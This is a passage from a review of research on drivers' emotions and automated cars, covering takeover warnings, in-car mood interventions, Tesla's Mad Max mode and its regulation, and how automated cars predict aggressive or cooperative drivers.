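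Warning time varies far more between experiments than takeover time varies between emotions. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) compared warnings of three and five seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request came seven seconds before a collision site, and drivers in the benchmark dataset had up to ten seconds. The largest difference between emotions in Du and colleagues' experiment was 0.19 seconds. Two more seconds of warning would be about ten times as long as that delay, but would not stop an angry driver from choosing to drive too fast afterwards.

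Secondary tasks have a better-established effect, although it depends on the comparison. Lo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Mental States and Machine*, cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people were significantly slower to take over after reading a newspaper than after monitoring the car. Du and colleagues cite several studies in which the type of task affected the quality of the takeover but not its speed. Doing a secondary task seems to delay the takeover, and the type of task may matter more for how well people then drive.

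Lo and colleagues set out to compare anger, sadness, happiness, two kinds of distraction and fatigue in a single experiment, which would show directly how much emotion matters. But their pilot had only six participants, three for each type of warning signal, which is far too few to rank the mental states. Its main findings concern the signals and the traffic situations. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a review, lists anger alongside distraction, drowsiness and fatigue as factors in takeover quality, but there is considerably less evidence for anger than this implies.

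### What a car could do about low readiness

The simplest response is to ask the driver to take over earlier. Du and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the car adapt the warning time to the driver's emotion. This works for a motorway exit or roadworks on a map, but the car can't warn earlier of a sudden obstacle. At 100 km/h, giving three more seconds of notice means recognising the problem 83 metres further away. A car that can do that could warn every driver earlier, whatever their emotion, unless early requests prove to be a nuisance or so frequent that drivers start ignoring them.

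The car could also help the driver by signalling where the danger is or which way to go, two kinds of signal that Lo and colleagues distinguish. In one experiment they cite, drivers who were shown the location of the danger understood the situation better and processed the information faster. In another, drivers responded more slowly and accelerated harder after instructions than after a plain warning. Showing the danger might particularly help an angry driver whose attention has narrowed, but this has not been tested.

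Umpaipant (2024) found in a simulator that alerts adapted to the driver's cognitive state improved response times and takeovers. This supports adapting alerts to distraction but provides little evidence about anger. More urgent sounds made drivers react faster in the online-game experiment, but they can worsen takeovers, according to the review of driver-state detection.

If the driver still isn't ready, the car could stop, though the definition of Level 3 does not guarantee that it can. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous. The car could reduce that danger by slowing down gradually or pulling onto the hard shoulder, provided the automation can still steer safely.

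Du and colleagues also suggested in 2020 that the car could delay or avoid the handover when the driver is in a negative state. Delay makes sense if the automation is still working well. For example, the car could stay on the motorway past its exit and take the next one. But in their experiment, drivers had only four seconds' notice of hazards that the automation could not handle. Waiting two seconds for an angry driver to calm down would have left only two more, about as long as the students needed just to touch the controls.

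Avoiding the handover is more promising if the car can brake by itself. A car travelling at speed v, t seconds from a stationary hazard, has a distance of v × t to stop in, so it must decelerate at v/(2t). At 35 mph and four seconds, that is about 2 m/s², fairly gentle braking. At 120 km/h it is 4.2 m/s², rising to 8.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop, if braking starts two seconds later. The car should therefore start slowing down when it issues the takeover request, whatever the driver's mood, and release the brakes once the driver has control.

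In the phone quarrel example, if the map shows roadworks a kilometre ahead, a car travelling at 120 km/h has 30 seconds before it reaches them. It could use the first part of that time to ask the driver to end the call and look at the road, and still have enough distance to stop if the driver does not respond. To do this, the car needs to detect only the call and where the driver is looking.

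## How a car can adapt to its driver's emotion and driving style

Outside a takeover, a car may have minutes rather than seconds to respond to its driver's mood. It can try to change the mood, or it can change how it drives. Designers who want to change the mood must decide which mood to aim for.

### The state designers aim for

Most designers aim for medium arousal and mildly pleasant feelings. The arousal part comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law. Cai and Lin added valence in a 2011 model, which Braun and colleagues describe as a hill over Russell's two scales. A simple way to write it is

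P = P_max − a(A − A₀)² − b(V − V₀)²

where P is driving performance, A is arousal, V is valence, and A₀ and V₀ mark the top of the hill. The constants a and b set how steeply performance falls on either side. Cai and Lin thought that great pleasure might be harmless in itself but usually raises arousal too far, so the target is a contented driver and not an elated one.

The model was tested on 15 students in a basic simulator. To find the model's peak, researchers need drivers at low, medium and high levels of both scales, which makes nine combinations, and 15 people are very few for that. The Yerkes-Dodson law is also a weak foundation for the model. Yerkes and Dodson gave electric shocks to mice learning to tell two boxes apart, and medium shocks worked best only when the boxes were hard to distinguish. If the same holds for driving, the best level of arousal differs between an empty motorway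 and a busy junction.

Later work supports parts of the model. Two simulator studies, with 25 and 26 people, found that participants drove better when they felt more pleasant emotions, although one also found slower reactions. In five experiments with 571 Israeli students, people who felt both happy and highly aroused were more willing to drive recklessly. Braun and colleagues conclude that the literature confirms the model, but that seems too strong. The evidence suggests that some extreme states are dangerous, but it doesn't identify an ideal state precisely enough to justify adjusting the mood of a driver who is already calm.

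### Music and light

The table gives the main experiments as Braun and colleagues summarise them. A dash means that their review gives no result.

| Intervention | Participants | Mood or body | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad music | 17, simulator | — | Worse with happy music, calmer and better with sad music |
| Blue light | 30, simulator | Less anger, lower blood pressure | — |
| Ambient light | 60 angry or sad drivers, simulator | — | Worse lane keeping |
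| Empathic voice | The same 60 drivers | Less anger and sadness | — |
| Guided slow breathing | 24, simulator | Slower breathing | No less safe |
| Reframing the event | 36 students, simulator | Fewer negative emotions | Better |
| Warning of congestion | 55, real roads | — | Less aggressive in anger-prone drivers, more aggressive in others |

Music is supposed to work by changing a driver's arousal and valence, but its effects on mood and on driving often differ. In a series of simulator studies with 132 American students, those who heard happy or sad music made fewer errors than those who heard none. The result for sad music is hard to reconcile with the idea that a car should try to put its driver in a pleasant mood. Angry drivers who played music they had chosen reacted faster than angry drivers without music, but also drove more aggressively. Music made no significant difference to how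 the students rated their emotions.

The systematic review *Effect of music on driving performance and physiological and psychological indicators* describes a study by Brodsky and Slor in which music improved drivers' mood but made aggressive driving, serious miscalculations and violations more likely. If a system that played this music had been evaluated by drivers' facial expressions, it would have appeared to work.

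Choosing the music is also difficult. The same review cites an experiment in which people found music they had chosen themselves less distracting and lively music chosen by the researchers more distracting. A car that replaced an angry driver's music with a calming playlist might therefore remove one cause of aggression but add a distraction. One playlist would not suit everyone either. *Effect of Music Listening on Physiological Condition, Mental Workload, and Driving Performance*, a simulator study, found that the effects of rock and light music varied with the driver's temperament.

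Coloured light at the edge of the driver's view is meant to calm the driver without demanding attention, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Blue light reduced anger in the 30-person experiment. In a 12-person experiment, blue and orange light improved driving but not mood, and the researchers thought the light had just made drivers more attentive. In the largest of the three experiments, light made lane keeping worse, especially among the angry drivers it was meant to help.

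### Voices, breathing and reframing

An empathic voice assistant acknowledges the driver's feelings or matches its tone to them. In early work by Clifford Nass and colleagues, drivers drove better and talked to the assistant more when its voice matched their level of arousal. The 60 angry or sad drivers in the table preferred empathic speech to visual feedback, light or a neutral assistant. Michael Braun led both that experiment and the review, which reports that the speech improved the drivers' emotions but not their driving.

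Researchers haven't agreed on what makes speech empathic, so results from one assistant may not apply to another. An experiment with 20 American drivers found that an angry-sounding voice made them more alert and less distracted. More recently, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied an in-car voice agent built on a large language model in *ChatGPT on the Road*. Liu and colleagues, who developed a talking driver-assistance system in Budapest, report that this agent improved lane keeping and trust. Conversation might have produced those improvements without empathy.

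Breathing guidance works directly on the body, since slow breathing tends to lower arousal. The 24 drivers in the table followed either spoken instructions or signals they could feel, and they found the physical signals less distracting and more natural. The exercise did not make driving less safe, which is encouraging. However, this does not show that it makes an angry driver safer, since a driver can breathe slowly and still intend to retaliate.

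Reframing has the best combination of results. If anger depends on how a driver judges an event, a different account of the event might reduce it. For instance, a voice could suggest that the slow driver in front may be looking for an address. In Harris and Nass's experiment (see table), students who heard such positive comments felt better and drove better than those who heard negative comments or none. The sample was small, and the method requires the car to have information about what happened, which it may have for a traffic jam but not for a quarrel.

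In 2021, Braun and colleagues listed carmakers' products and concept cars that used music, light or temperature to influence the driver, but none that used reframing. The evidence for temperature is fairly good. In experiments with 67 people, cool air made drivers more alert and improved their driving, but those experiments were about fatigue.

### Warnings, speed and false alarms

In Johnson and McKnight's on-road experiment, warning drivers about congestion helped those who anger easily but made the others, who did not need the warning, more aggressive. A warning should reduce anger by removing the surprise, but this one may have irritated people who would otherwise have taken the congestion calmly. The result needs repeating because splitting 55 drivers by temperament leaves small groups.

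Warnings about the driver's own emotion have not worked much better. In a simulator study with 328 Germans, participants preferred a continuous display of their state to warnings, although emotion-recognition software indicated that the warnings cheered them up. Showing the 60 angry or sad drivers an emoji of their mood could make that mood worse. Spoken offers of entertainment made their faces look happier, but distracted them and worsened their driving.

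A short calculation shows how much false alarms matter. Let q be the share of alarms that are right, b the reduction in risk when the car responds to a driver who really is angry, and h the increase in risk when it responds to one who is not. The response makes driving safer overall only if qb > (1 − q)h, or

b/h > (1 − q)/q

If 24% of alarms are right, as in the more realistic of the earlier estimates for mild anger, responding to them does more good than harm only if the benefit of a correct response is more than 3.2 times the harm of a mistaken one. If only 3.5% are right, the benefit must be about 28 times the harm. Calming speech is unlikely to meet either condition if it annoys drivers, and it probably will, since Ngo and colleagues repeated a false alert to frustrate their participants. Drivers may also feel patronised by advice they did not ask for.

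Reducing the car's speed could make driving safer even if the driver's mood stays the same. Dinerstein quotes a researcher who worked on the meta-analysis of aggressive driving and suggests slowing the car as a last step, after quieting the cabin and playing relaxing music. Braun and colleagues review eight kinds of intervention, none of which includes reducing speed. Its drawback is that being held up is one of the main things that make drivers angry. Leaving a longer gap in front might provoke drivers less, because the journey takes almost the same time.

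### Hazards before sympathy

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues presented a system that combines a spoken hazard report with emotional support. It takes a three-second clip of speech and a picture of the road. One neural network extracts features from the sound, another extracts them from the picture, and a third combines them. A language model, Qwen3-8B, then writes the message. The hazard report always comes first so that sympathy does not delay the warning or distract from it. In one example, the system tells a sad driver in snow that the car ahead is close and asks for gentle braking, then adds that "snowy conditions may feel heavier today".

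The order makes sense, but speech is slow. The 16-word hazard report in that example would take about 6.4 seconds to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 89 metres in that time. Messages of this length suit general conditions such as fog, but a sudden hazard needs a sound or automatic braking.

Liu and colleagues rate the system with a score they call CARE, for Context-Aware Road-Emotion Evaluation:

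CARE = 0.45 × emotion accuracy + 0.45 × risk score + 0.10 × message similarity

Each of the three parts is scored from 0 to 100. The risk score is an F1 score for how well the system lists the hazards in the picture. Message similarity measures how closely the advice resembles a reference text built from templates. The system scored 63.8, 83.5 and 66.8 on the three parts, which gives a CARE score of 72.97. Simply combining separate results from sound and picture gave a score of 72.64.

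Recognition therefore determines 90% of the score, which doesn't measure whether anyone became calmer or drove better. The researchers tested the system only on their artificial pairs of acted speech and road pictures, and nobody drove with it.

One result also casts doubt on the emotion figure. A version of the system that received only the road picture still identified the speaker's emotion 59.1% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six emotions in the speech collection. A picture of a road should not reveal how an actor in a studio sounded. The pairing of speech with pictures may have matched certain emotions with certain roads, in which case the system could learn to guess the emotion from the road conditions, such as sadness from snow.

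### Being driven in one's own style

Designers can also make driving style a setting and match it to the car's owner. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a moving simulator to test the common assumption that people want to be driven the way they drive. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 steered along five kilometres of winding rural road while the researchers secretly recorded them. The car then drove them along the same road in four styles, each in dry and in rainy weather.

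Of the four driving styles, one replayed the person's own steering. The "passive" and "sporty" styles came from the gentle and sharp ends of the range in earlier recordings of real drivers, and the fourth kept the car in the middle of the lane. The passive style also moved the car away from oncoming lorries.

| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Relaxation (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
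| Passive | 8.40 | 8.62 | 3.95 |
| Middle of the lane | 7.92 | 7.79 | 3.89 |
| Own steering replayed | 7.06 | 7.05 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.60 | 3.04 |

People preferred the passive car to a replay of their own steering, and only 18% clearly recognised the replay as theirs. This may be partly because the replay included every clumsy correction they had made on an unfamiliar simulator. Results from other studies are mixed on whether people like their own style, and one study suggests that they prefer the style they believe is theirs, which is often gentler than the way they actually drive.

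In Haselberger and colleagues' study, participants with higher "angry" scores on the driving-style questionnaire felt less comfortable and less relaxed whatever driving style the car used. The correlations were about −0.22 for comfort and −0.14 for relaxation during the ride, so anger scores accounted for roughly 5% and 2% of the variation. With 32 people, correlations that small would not be significant. The very low p-values reported imply that the researchers counted each person's repeated ratings as if they came from different people. The finding is tentative, but it gives no reason to think that a sportier driving style would please an angry owner. They also cite research in which passengers rated aggressive styles lowest whatever their mood.

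A better argument for partly copying an aggressive owner is that, if the car drives too timidly, the owner may switch the automation off and drive worse than it would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calm car has a relative crash risk of 1, the impatient owner has a risk of 3, and the owner takes over for 10% of the journey. The average risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An assertive mode that the owner never switched off would be safer only if its risk were below 1.2.

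This argument justifies at most a small concession, and other road users would share the risk without having chosen it. A car could reasonably copy preferences that mainly affect the people inside, such as how quickly it pulls away from an empty junction, but it should not copy tailgating or speeding.

### Mad Max mode and its regulators

Tesla already offers assertive driving as a setting. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. The driver picks the profile, so the car doesn't need to estimate emotion, but the choice may well depend on mood. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US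 agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* that Tesla reposted a message recommending the mode to people who are running late.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information and said that the human at the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. The agency had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concern FSD in general, so they provide no evidence about the new mode. OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the mode inconsistently. It calls the mode an incident that caused harm or raised its risk, but treats one news article about it as describing only a hazard because the article reported no accidents.

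Choosing a driving profile gives Tesla drivers only limited control over the car's speed. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains that Tesla removed the driver's own maximum speed setting when it introduced the five profiles, which run from Sloth to Mad Max. Each profile sets both speed and style, and its behaviour can change with a software update. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. Owners pay any fines, and many say they take over because the speed is wrong. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has ruled out restoring the old setting. The company is instead training the car to suit its occupants' preferences, which will lead to more speeding if those preferences include it.

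According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026), European drivers got two speed settings instead of Mad Max mode: "Speed Offset", which lets the car exceed the limit by a margin they choose, and "Contextual Max Speed", which follows the flow of traffic. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026, and several countries accepted that approval. Estonian and Danish officials pointed out that the driver remains responsible. The Swedish Transport Administration objected that systematic speeding by automated systems undermines the law and the safety benefits of automation.

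Other groups raised similar objections in September. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, Sinkewicz (2026) described a Belgian road safety group's test around Brussels, in which the car broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) called on EU governments to reject both speed functions.

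Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved Tesla's request in November to cut the permitted excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, that lowers the highest permitted speed from 75 to 55 km/h. The braking distance from the highest permitted speed would then be 21% longer than at the limit, instead of 125%.

Even after the cut, the European Commission requires further safety changes before EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's article *Tesla Assisted Driving*, whose title is the system's new name. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. If the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it will lapse after six months.

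Holding the driver responsible does not work when a car has no driver. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petition's evidence is three links to video footage. The agency estimates that there are about 1,000 Robotaxis and lists no crashes or injuries. It is still deciding whether the allegations justify an investigation.

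## How an automated car can recognise aggressive drivers around it

An automated car has to judge the drivers around it by how their cars move, and most of them are nearby for less than a minute.

### From tracking to planning

The car's cameras, radar or laser sensors track each nearby vehicle. Software uses the changes in position to calculate the vehicle's speed, jerk and headway (the distance or time to the vehicle in front) and to detect lane changes. It then summarises this motion as a driving style or as a few numbers in a model of the driver.

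*An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) classifies drivers by driving style. An algorithm called k-means sorts recorded drivers into three groups by how similarly they move, and the researchers call these groups aggressive, normal and conservative. A classifier trained on the groups then estimates how likely a new driver is to belong to each one. K-means would produce three groups even if every recorded driver were considerate, so a driver who resembles the "aggressive" group may not be aggressive in the usual sense.

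The software uses the driver's style to predict what the driver may do next. It should predict a range of possible manoeuvres, because their average can be badly wrong. For example, if a driver will either brake to let the automated car in or speed up to keep it out, the average is a steady speed, which is wrong in both cases. The planner then chooses a path that leaves enough room for the likely manoeuvres and for any unlikely ones that would otherwise cause a crash.

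### A merge with the Intelligent Driver Model

Instead of a style, the car can estimate a driver's settings in a traffic model. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a driver's acceleration as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

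where s* is the gap the driver wants:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is the speed they would choose on an empty road, s is the actual gap to the vehicle in front, and Δv is how much faster they are going than that vehicle. The smallest gap they accept in standing traffic is s₀, and the time gap they like to keep is T. Their maximum acceleration is a, and the braking they find comfortable is b. The exponent δ, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how acceleration fades as the driver nears v₀.

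When both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), Δv is zero and the last term of s* disappears. With s₀ = 2 m, a driver with a T of 1.5 seconds wants a gap of 2 + 30 × 1.5 = 47 m. A driver with a T of 0.8 seconds wants 26 m.

An automated car can measure the present gap directly, so T is useful mainly for predicting how the gap will change. Suppose the car is about to merge into a 40 m gap between a driver and the vehicle ahead, with all three vehicles moving at 30 m/s. The table shows the model's predictions for a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s² and a desired speed far above 30 m/s.

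| Driver's time gap T | Gap the driver wants | First reaction | Gap after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 47 m | Slows at 0.38 m/s² | About 44 m |
| 0.8 s | 26 m | Speeds up at 0.58 m/s² | About 33 m |

If the automated car is 5 m long and its planner requires at least 15 m in front and behind, it needs a 35 m gap. It can enter ahead of the first driver at any time in those ten seconds, but ahead of the second only in about the first seven. If it cannot reach the gap by then, it should slow down early and merge behind that driver. If the type of driver is unknown, the planner should assume that the gap will close.

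The car can't estimate T from a single measurement of the gap, because the gap also depends on the driver's desired speed. In the model, drivers close to their desired speed settle at a gap of s* / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ), which is longer than s*. A driver with a T of 0.8 seconds and a desired speed of 118 km/h would settle 47 m behind the vehicle in front, and so would a driver with a T of 1.5 seconds and a much higher desired speed. The car could distinguish them by measuring their gaps at several speeds, if they stay nearby long enough.

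The model also leaves out lane changes, so it cannot predict whether a driver will let another car in. If the automated car merges 25 m ahead at the same speed, the modelled driver with the longer T brakes at about 2.5 m/s², while the one with the shorter T hardly brakes because they accept a short gap. A real driver who follows closely might instead resent the merge and tailgate the automated car.

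### Jerk and rated aggressiveness

Abrupt braking is another possible sign of an aggressive driver. In *Can vehicle longitudinal jerk be used to identify aggressive drivers?*, Feng, Bao and colleagues (2017) used sensor data from an existing naturalistic driving study to count how often drivers produced large positive jerk (rate of change of acceleration) with the accelerator and large negative jerk with the brake. They separated aggressive from normal drivers in three ways, based on speeding, tailgating, and involvement in crashes or near-crashes. The aggressive group had higher counts under all three classifications, and braking jerk seemed to identify them better than accelerator jerk.

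Later work at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden partly confirmed this. *A method for identifying aggressive driving by using naturalistic driving data* (2018) found that tailgaters used large negative jerk significantly more often. Kovaceva's *Identification of aggressive driving from naturalistic data in car-following situations* found that negative jerk helped to identify aggression among tailgaters, while positive jerk helped among drivers classed as violators. But an automated car can detect tailgating directly, so it has little need to infer it from jerk.

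Jerk is also much harder to measure from outside the car. Feng and colleagues had data from the drivers' own cars, while another car has to calculate jerk from changes in position or speed. With four positions measured half a second apart, each with a random error of 10 cm, the typical error in jerk is √20 × 0.1 / 0.5³, or about 3.6 m/s³. Smoothing reduces this error but blurs a sudden stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that connected cars could warn surrounding vehicles, which would avoid the measurement problem if aggressive drivers' cars reported their own drivers.

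Road conditions affect jerk too. *Evaluating longitudinal speed control dynamics approaching work zones* found that continuous road markings, or added visual and sound warnings, reduced the size of negative jerk by about 0.3 m/s³ as drivers first approached roadworks. A driver who brakes abruptly may therefore have been poorly warned rather than aggressive.

To check any of these signs, researchers need an independent judgement of how aggressive the driver is. In *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people drove the same car around the same 22 km route in Changchun, China. They were allowed to speed but not to run red lights. Each driver and an expert riding in the car then rated the driver's aggressiveness from 1 to 5. Drivers rated themselves as more aggressive on the motorway than in the city, while the expert's ratings barely changed, perhaps because the expert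 was comparing drivers with one another.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the two ratings and rounded the result, which put 12 drivers at level 2, 46 at level 3, 35 at level 4 and 7 at level 5. They trained six classifiers on measurements such as speed, acceleration and accelerator position. The best reached a "consistency" of 80%, but this score counts answers one level off as half right, so exact agreement could have been as low as 60%. Rating every driver level 3 would score 69.5%, since that would be right for 46 drivers and one level off for 47.

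The classifier had about half an hour of driving in the same car, including accelerator data that no outside observer has. An automated car would have to do the same job from a few seconds of each vehicle's motion, for drivers in all kinds of vehicles.

### Selfish and cooperative drivers

A merging car may learn more from a driver's willingness to make room than from their general aggressiveness. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated this willingness with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against those of others. They expressed it as an angle φ:

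utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

A driver at 0° considers only their own reward, one at 45° gives equal weight to their own and the other driver's, and one at −45° gains from the other driver's loss. Suppose that letting a car in delays a driver by one unit of time and saves the other driver two. Yielding then changes the first driver's utility by −cos φ + 2 sin φ, where φ is that driver's angle. The change is positive at any angle between about 27° and 90°, so a driver at 45° makes room but one at 0° does not.

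The software estimates the angle by predicting a path for each of several possible angles and choosing the angle whose path best matches the driver's actual movement. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on a Californian highway.

| Prediction method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Other cars treated as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all selfish | 0.947 |
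| Drivers respond to each other, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Drivers respond to each other, angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The reported 25% gain is a reduction in squared error, so the typical error in distance fell by only about 13% (√0.753 is 0.87). Most of the gain came from estimating the angle, since modelling the interaction with selfish drivers gained just 5%.

The angle does not seem to describe a lasting driving style. In one merge, a driver appeared selfish when leaving too little room, more cooperative three seconds later after dropping back, and selfish again after closing the gap. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, probably because the merging lane was ending. In a simulated merge, the estimate was unreliable until the two cars began to affect each other, which is late for a planner choosing a gap in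 advance.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the more basic objection that some rewards cannot be clearly assigned to one driver or the other. Avoiding a collision, for example, benefits both. An angle estimated at a merge may therefore mean something different at a junction.

### Whether style improves newer predictions

*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) combines the same measure with a diffusion model, a newer kind of predictor that starts with random noise and refines it step by step. The system estimates each driver's angle from three seconds of motion. It then generates possible paths for the next five seconds, taking into account that angle and the path the automated car plans to follow.

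Zhou and colleagues also used recordings of American and German highways to test versions without these inputs. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions.

| Version | American data | German data |
|---|---|---|
| No driver angle and no planned path | 0.41 m | 0.37 m |
| Planned path, every driver at 0° | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| Planned path, every driver at 45° | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
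| Planned path, every driver at 90° | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Planned path, estimated angle | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Comparing the last row with the 45° row is the fairest test of style, because both versions use the planned path. Estimating each driver's angle reduced the average error by 3 to 4 cm, or about 10% to 14%. At the end of the five seconds, the error was 7 cm lower on the American data and 14 cm lower on the German data. These averages include a lot of uneventful driving, so the benefit in a contested merge could be larger.

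These errors probably make the system look more accurate than it is, because measures of this kind normally count only the closest of several predicted paths, and a car has no way to identify that path in advance. By a different measure, the American predictions still had a root mean square error of 2.85 m after five seconds. The recordings also contain only ordinary traffic, so the "planned" path was presumably the one a human driver went on to take, whereas a real planner may revise its path.

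The fitted angle can improve predictions, but it is a doubtful guide to a driver's character. In an example merge, the estimated angle for a slow driver rose to about 135°. Because cos 135° is negative, the formula implies that the driver wanted to be worse off, but the driver may just have been stuck in slow traffic.

Other recent predictors do not use named driving styles. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups recorded paths by type of behaviour and generates one candidate path for each type consistent with the vehicle's motion so far. The system outperformed leading alternatives, so a car can predict a range of manoeuvres without deciding whether a driver is aggressive.

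Extra information can make predictions worse. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) found that data on many of the surrounding road users made state-of-the-art predictors less accurate. Training the networks to ignore unhelpful data improved accuracy in many cases. Designers should therefore check whether predictions get worse without an estimate of driving style.

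Better predictions are useful only if they improve the car's plans. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) infers whether an approaching driver will yield to a car merging from a slip road. It had no collisions in 20 runs, while two other planners had two (10%) and five (25%). The safer of those two took 11.5 seconds to merge on average, compared with 8.3 seconds for the new planner. Twenty runs at about 9 km/h are a small test, and a planner with a true collision rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of completing them without a collision. Even so, inferring whether the driver will yield is the right aim, because a safe merge depends on what the driver does rather than on their personality.

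### Would 5 km/h identify an aggressive driver?

Science 2.0's *What Aggressive Driving Means For Automated Cars* (2023) reports that Zhizhuo Su, who led the University of Warwick meta-analysis of aggressive driving, suggested its measurements "may help the autonomous vehicles identify potential aggressive driving" around them. The clearest of those measurements was the average speed difference of about 5 km/h, but this is no better for identifying an individual aggressive driver when speed is measured from outside the car than from inside.

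Suppose that aggressive drivers on a certain road average 5.32 km/h faster than calm ones, and that speeds in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. A randomly chosen aggressive driver would then be faster than a randomly chosen calm one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups drove at the same speeds. If the car flagged everyone faster than 90% of calm drivers, it would catch only 23% of the aggressive ones. If one driver in 20 were aggressive, about 11% of the flagged drivers would be aggressive.

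Combining speed with following distance, lane changes and missing indicator signals would work better than speed alone, but these signs tend to occur together, so each adds less information than it would if they were independent. The research by Su and colleagues is more useful as a guide to what a car should measure than as a source of thresholds. An automated car should give room to a car approaching from behind at high speed, whether or not its driver meets a definition of aggression.

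### What an emotion label could add

If software guesses a driver's emotion from the car's movements, the guess contains no information beyond those movements. In symbols,

P(next move | motion, label) = P(next move | motion)

whenever the software calculates the label from the motion alone. The same is true of the angle in SocialTraj, yet estimating it improved the predictions. A good summary can help a network that has limited data to learn from. An emotion label might help in the same way, but researchers would need recordings of traffic in which they knew what the drivers felt, and none of the predictors above uses such a label.

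Knowing another driver's emotion could help an automated car predict what they will do, if the car had separate evidence of that emotion, such as a long blast of the horn or an angry gesture through an open window. A hurried tailgater will probably overtake and drive off, whereas an angry one may overtake and then brake hard in front. The car could prepare for hard braking by dropping back after any tailgater overtakes. This would delay it by only a second or two, so an emotion estimate would have to be quite accurate to work better than dropping back every time.

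### How people drive around automated cars

Some drivers take advantage of automated cars without being angry. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes first at a stop sign even when it is a Waymo robotaxi's turn, because she knows the robotaxi will stop. She is happy to meet one there, so an emotion detector would probably rate her as cheerful.

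*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best measurements of such behaviour. It uses Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of Waymos and 9.57 m in front of human drivers. When the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.51 m and 9.25 m, so speed alone does not explain the difference.

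Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may have learned that its braking is reliable and that a shorter gap is safe enough. The researchers describe the faster cut-ins in front of Waymos as higher closing speeds and see them as support for the first explanation. But in 91.4% of these cases the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking. At the median speed difference of 6.9 km/h, the gap would grow by 1.9 m every second, so a faster driver can cut in closer without creating more danger.

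The shortest gaps, under 5 m, were also rarer in front of Waymos, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4%. Waymos leave more room ahead, which affects other drivers' opportunities to cut in. The recordings therefore show that people cut in differently around Waymos, but they are weak evidence of deliberate bullying.

Experiments come closer to showing intent. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, cited by Alhuraish and colleagues, people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated vehicle, which the researchers attributed to its defensive driving. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that people took the right of way from self-driving cars in a simplified online driving task.

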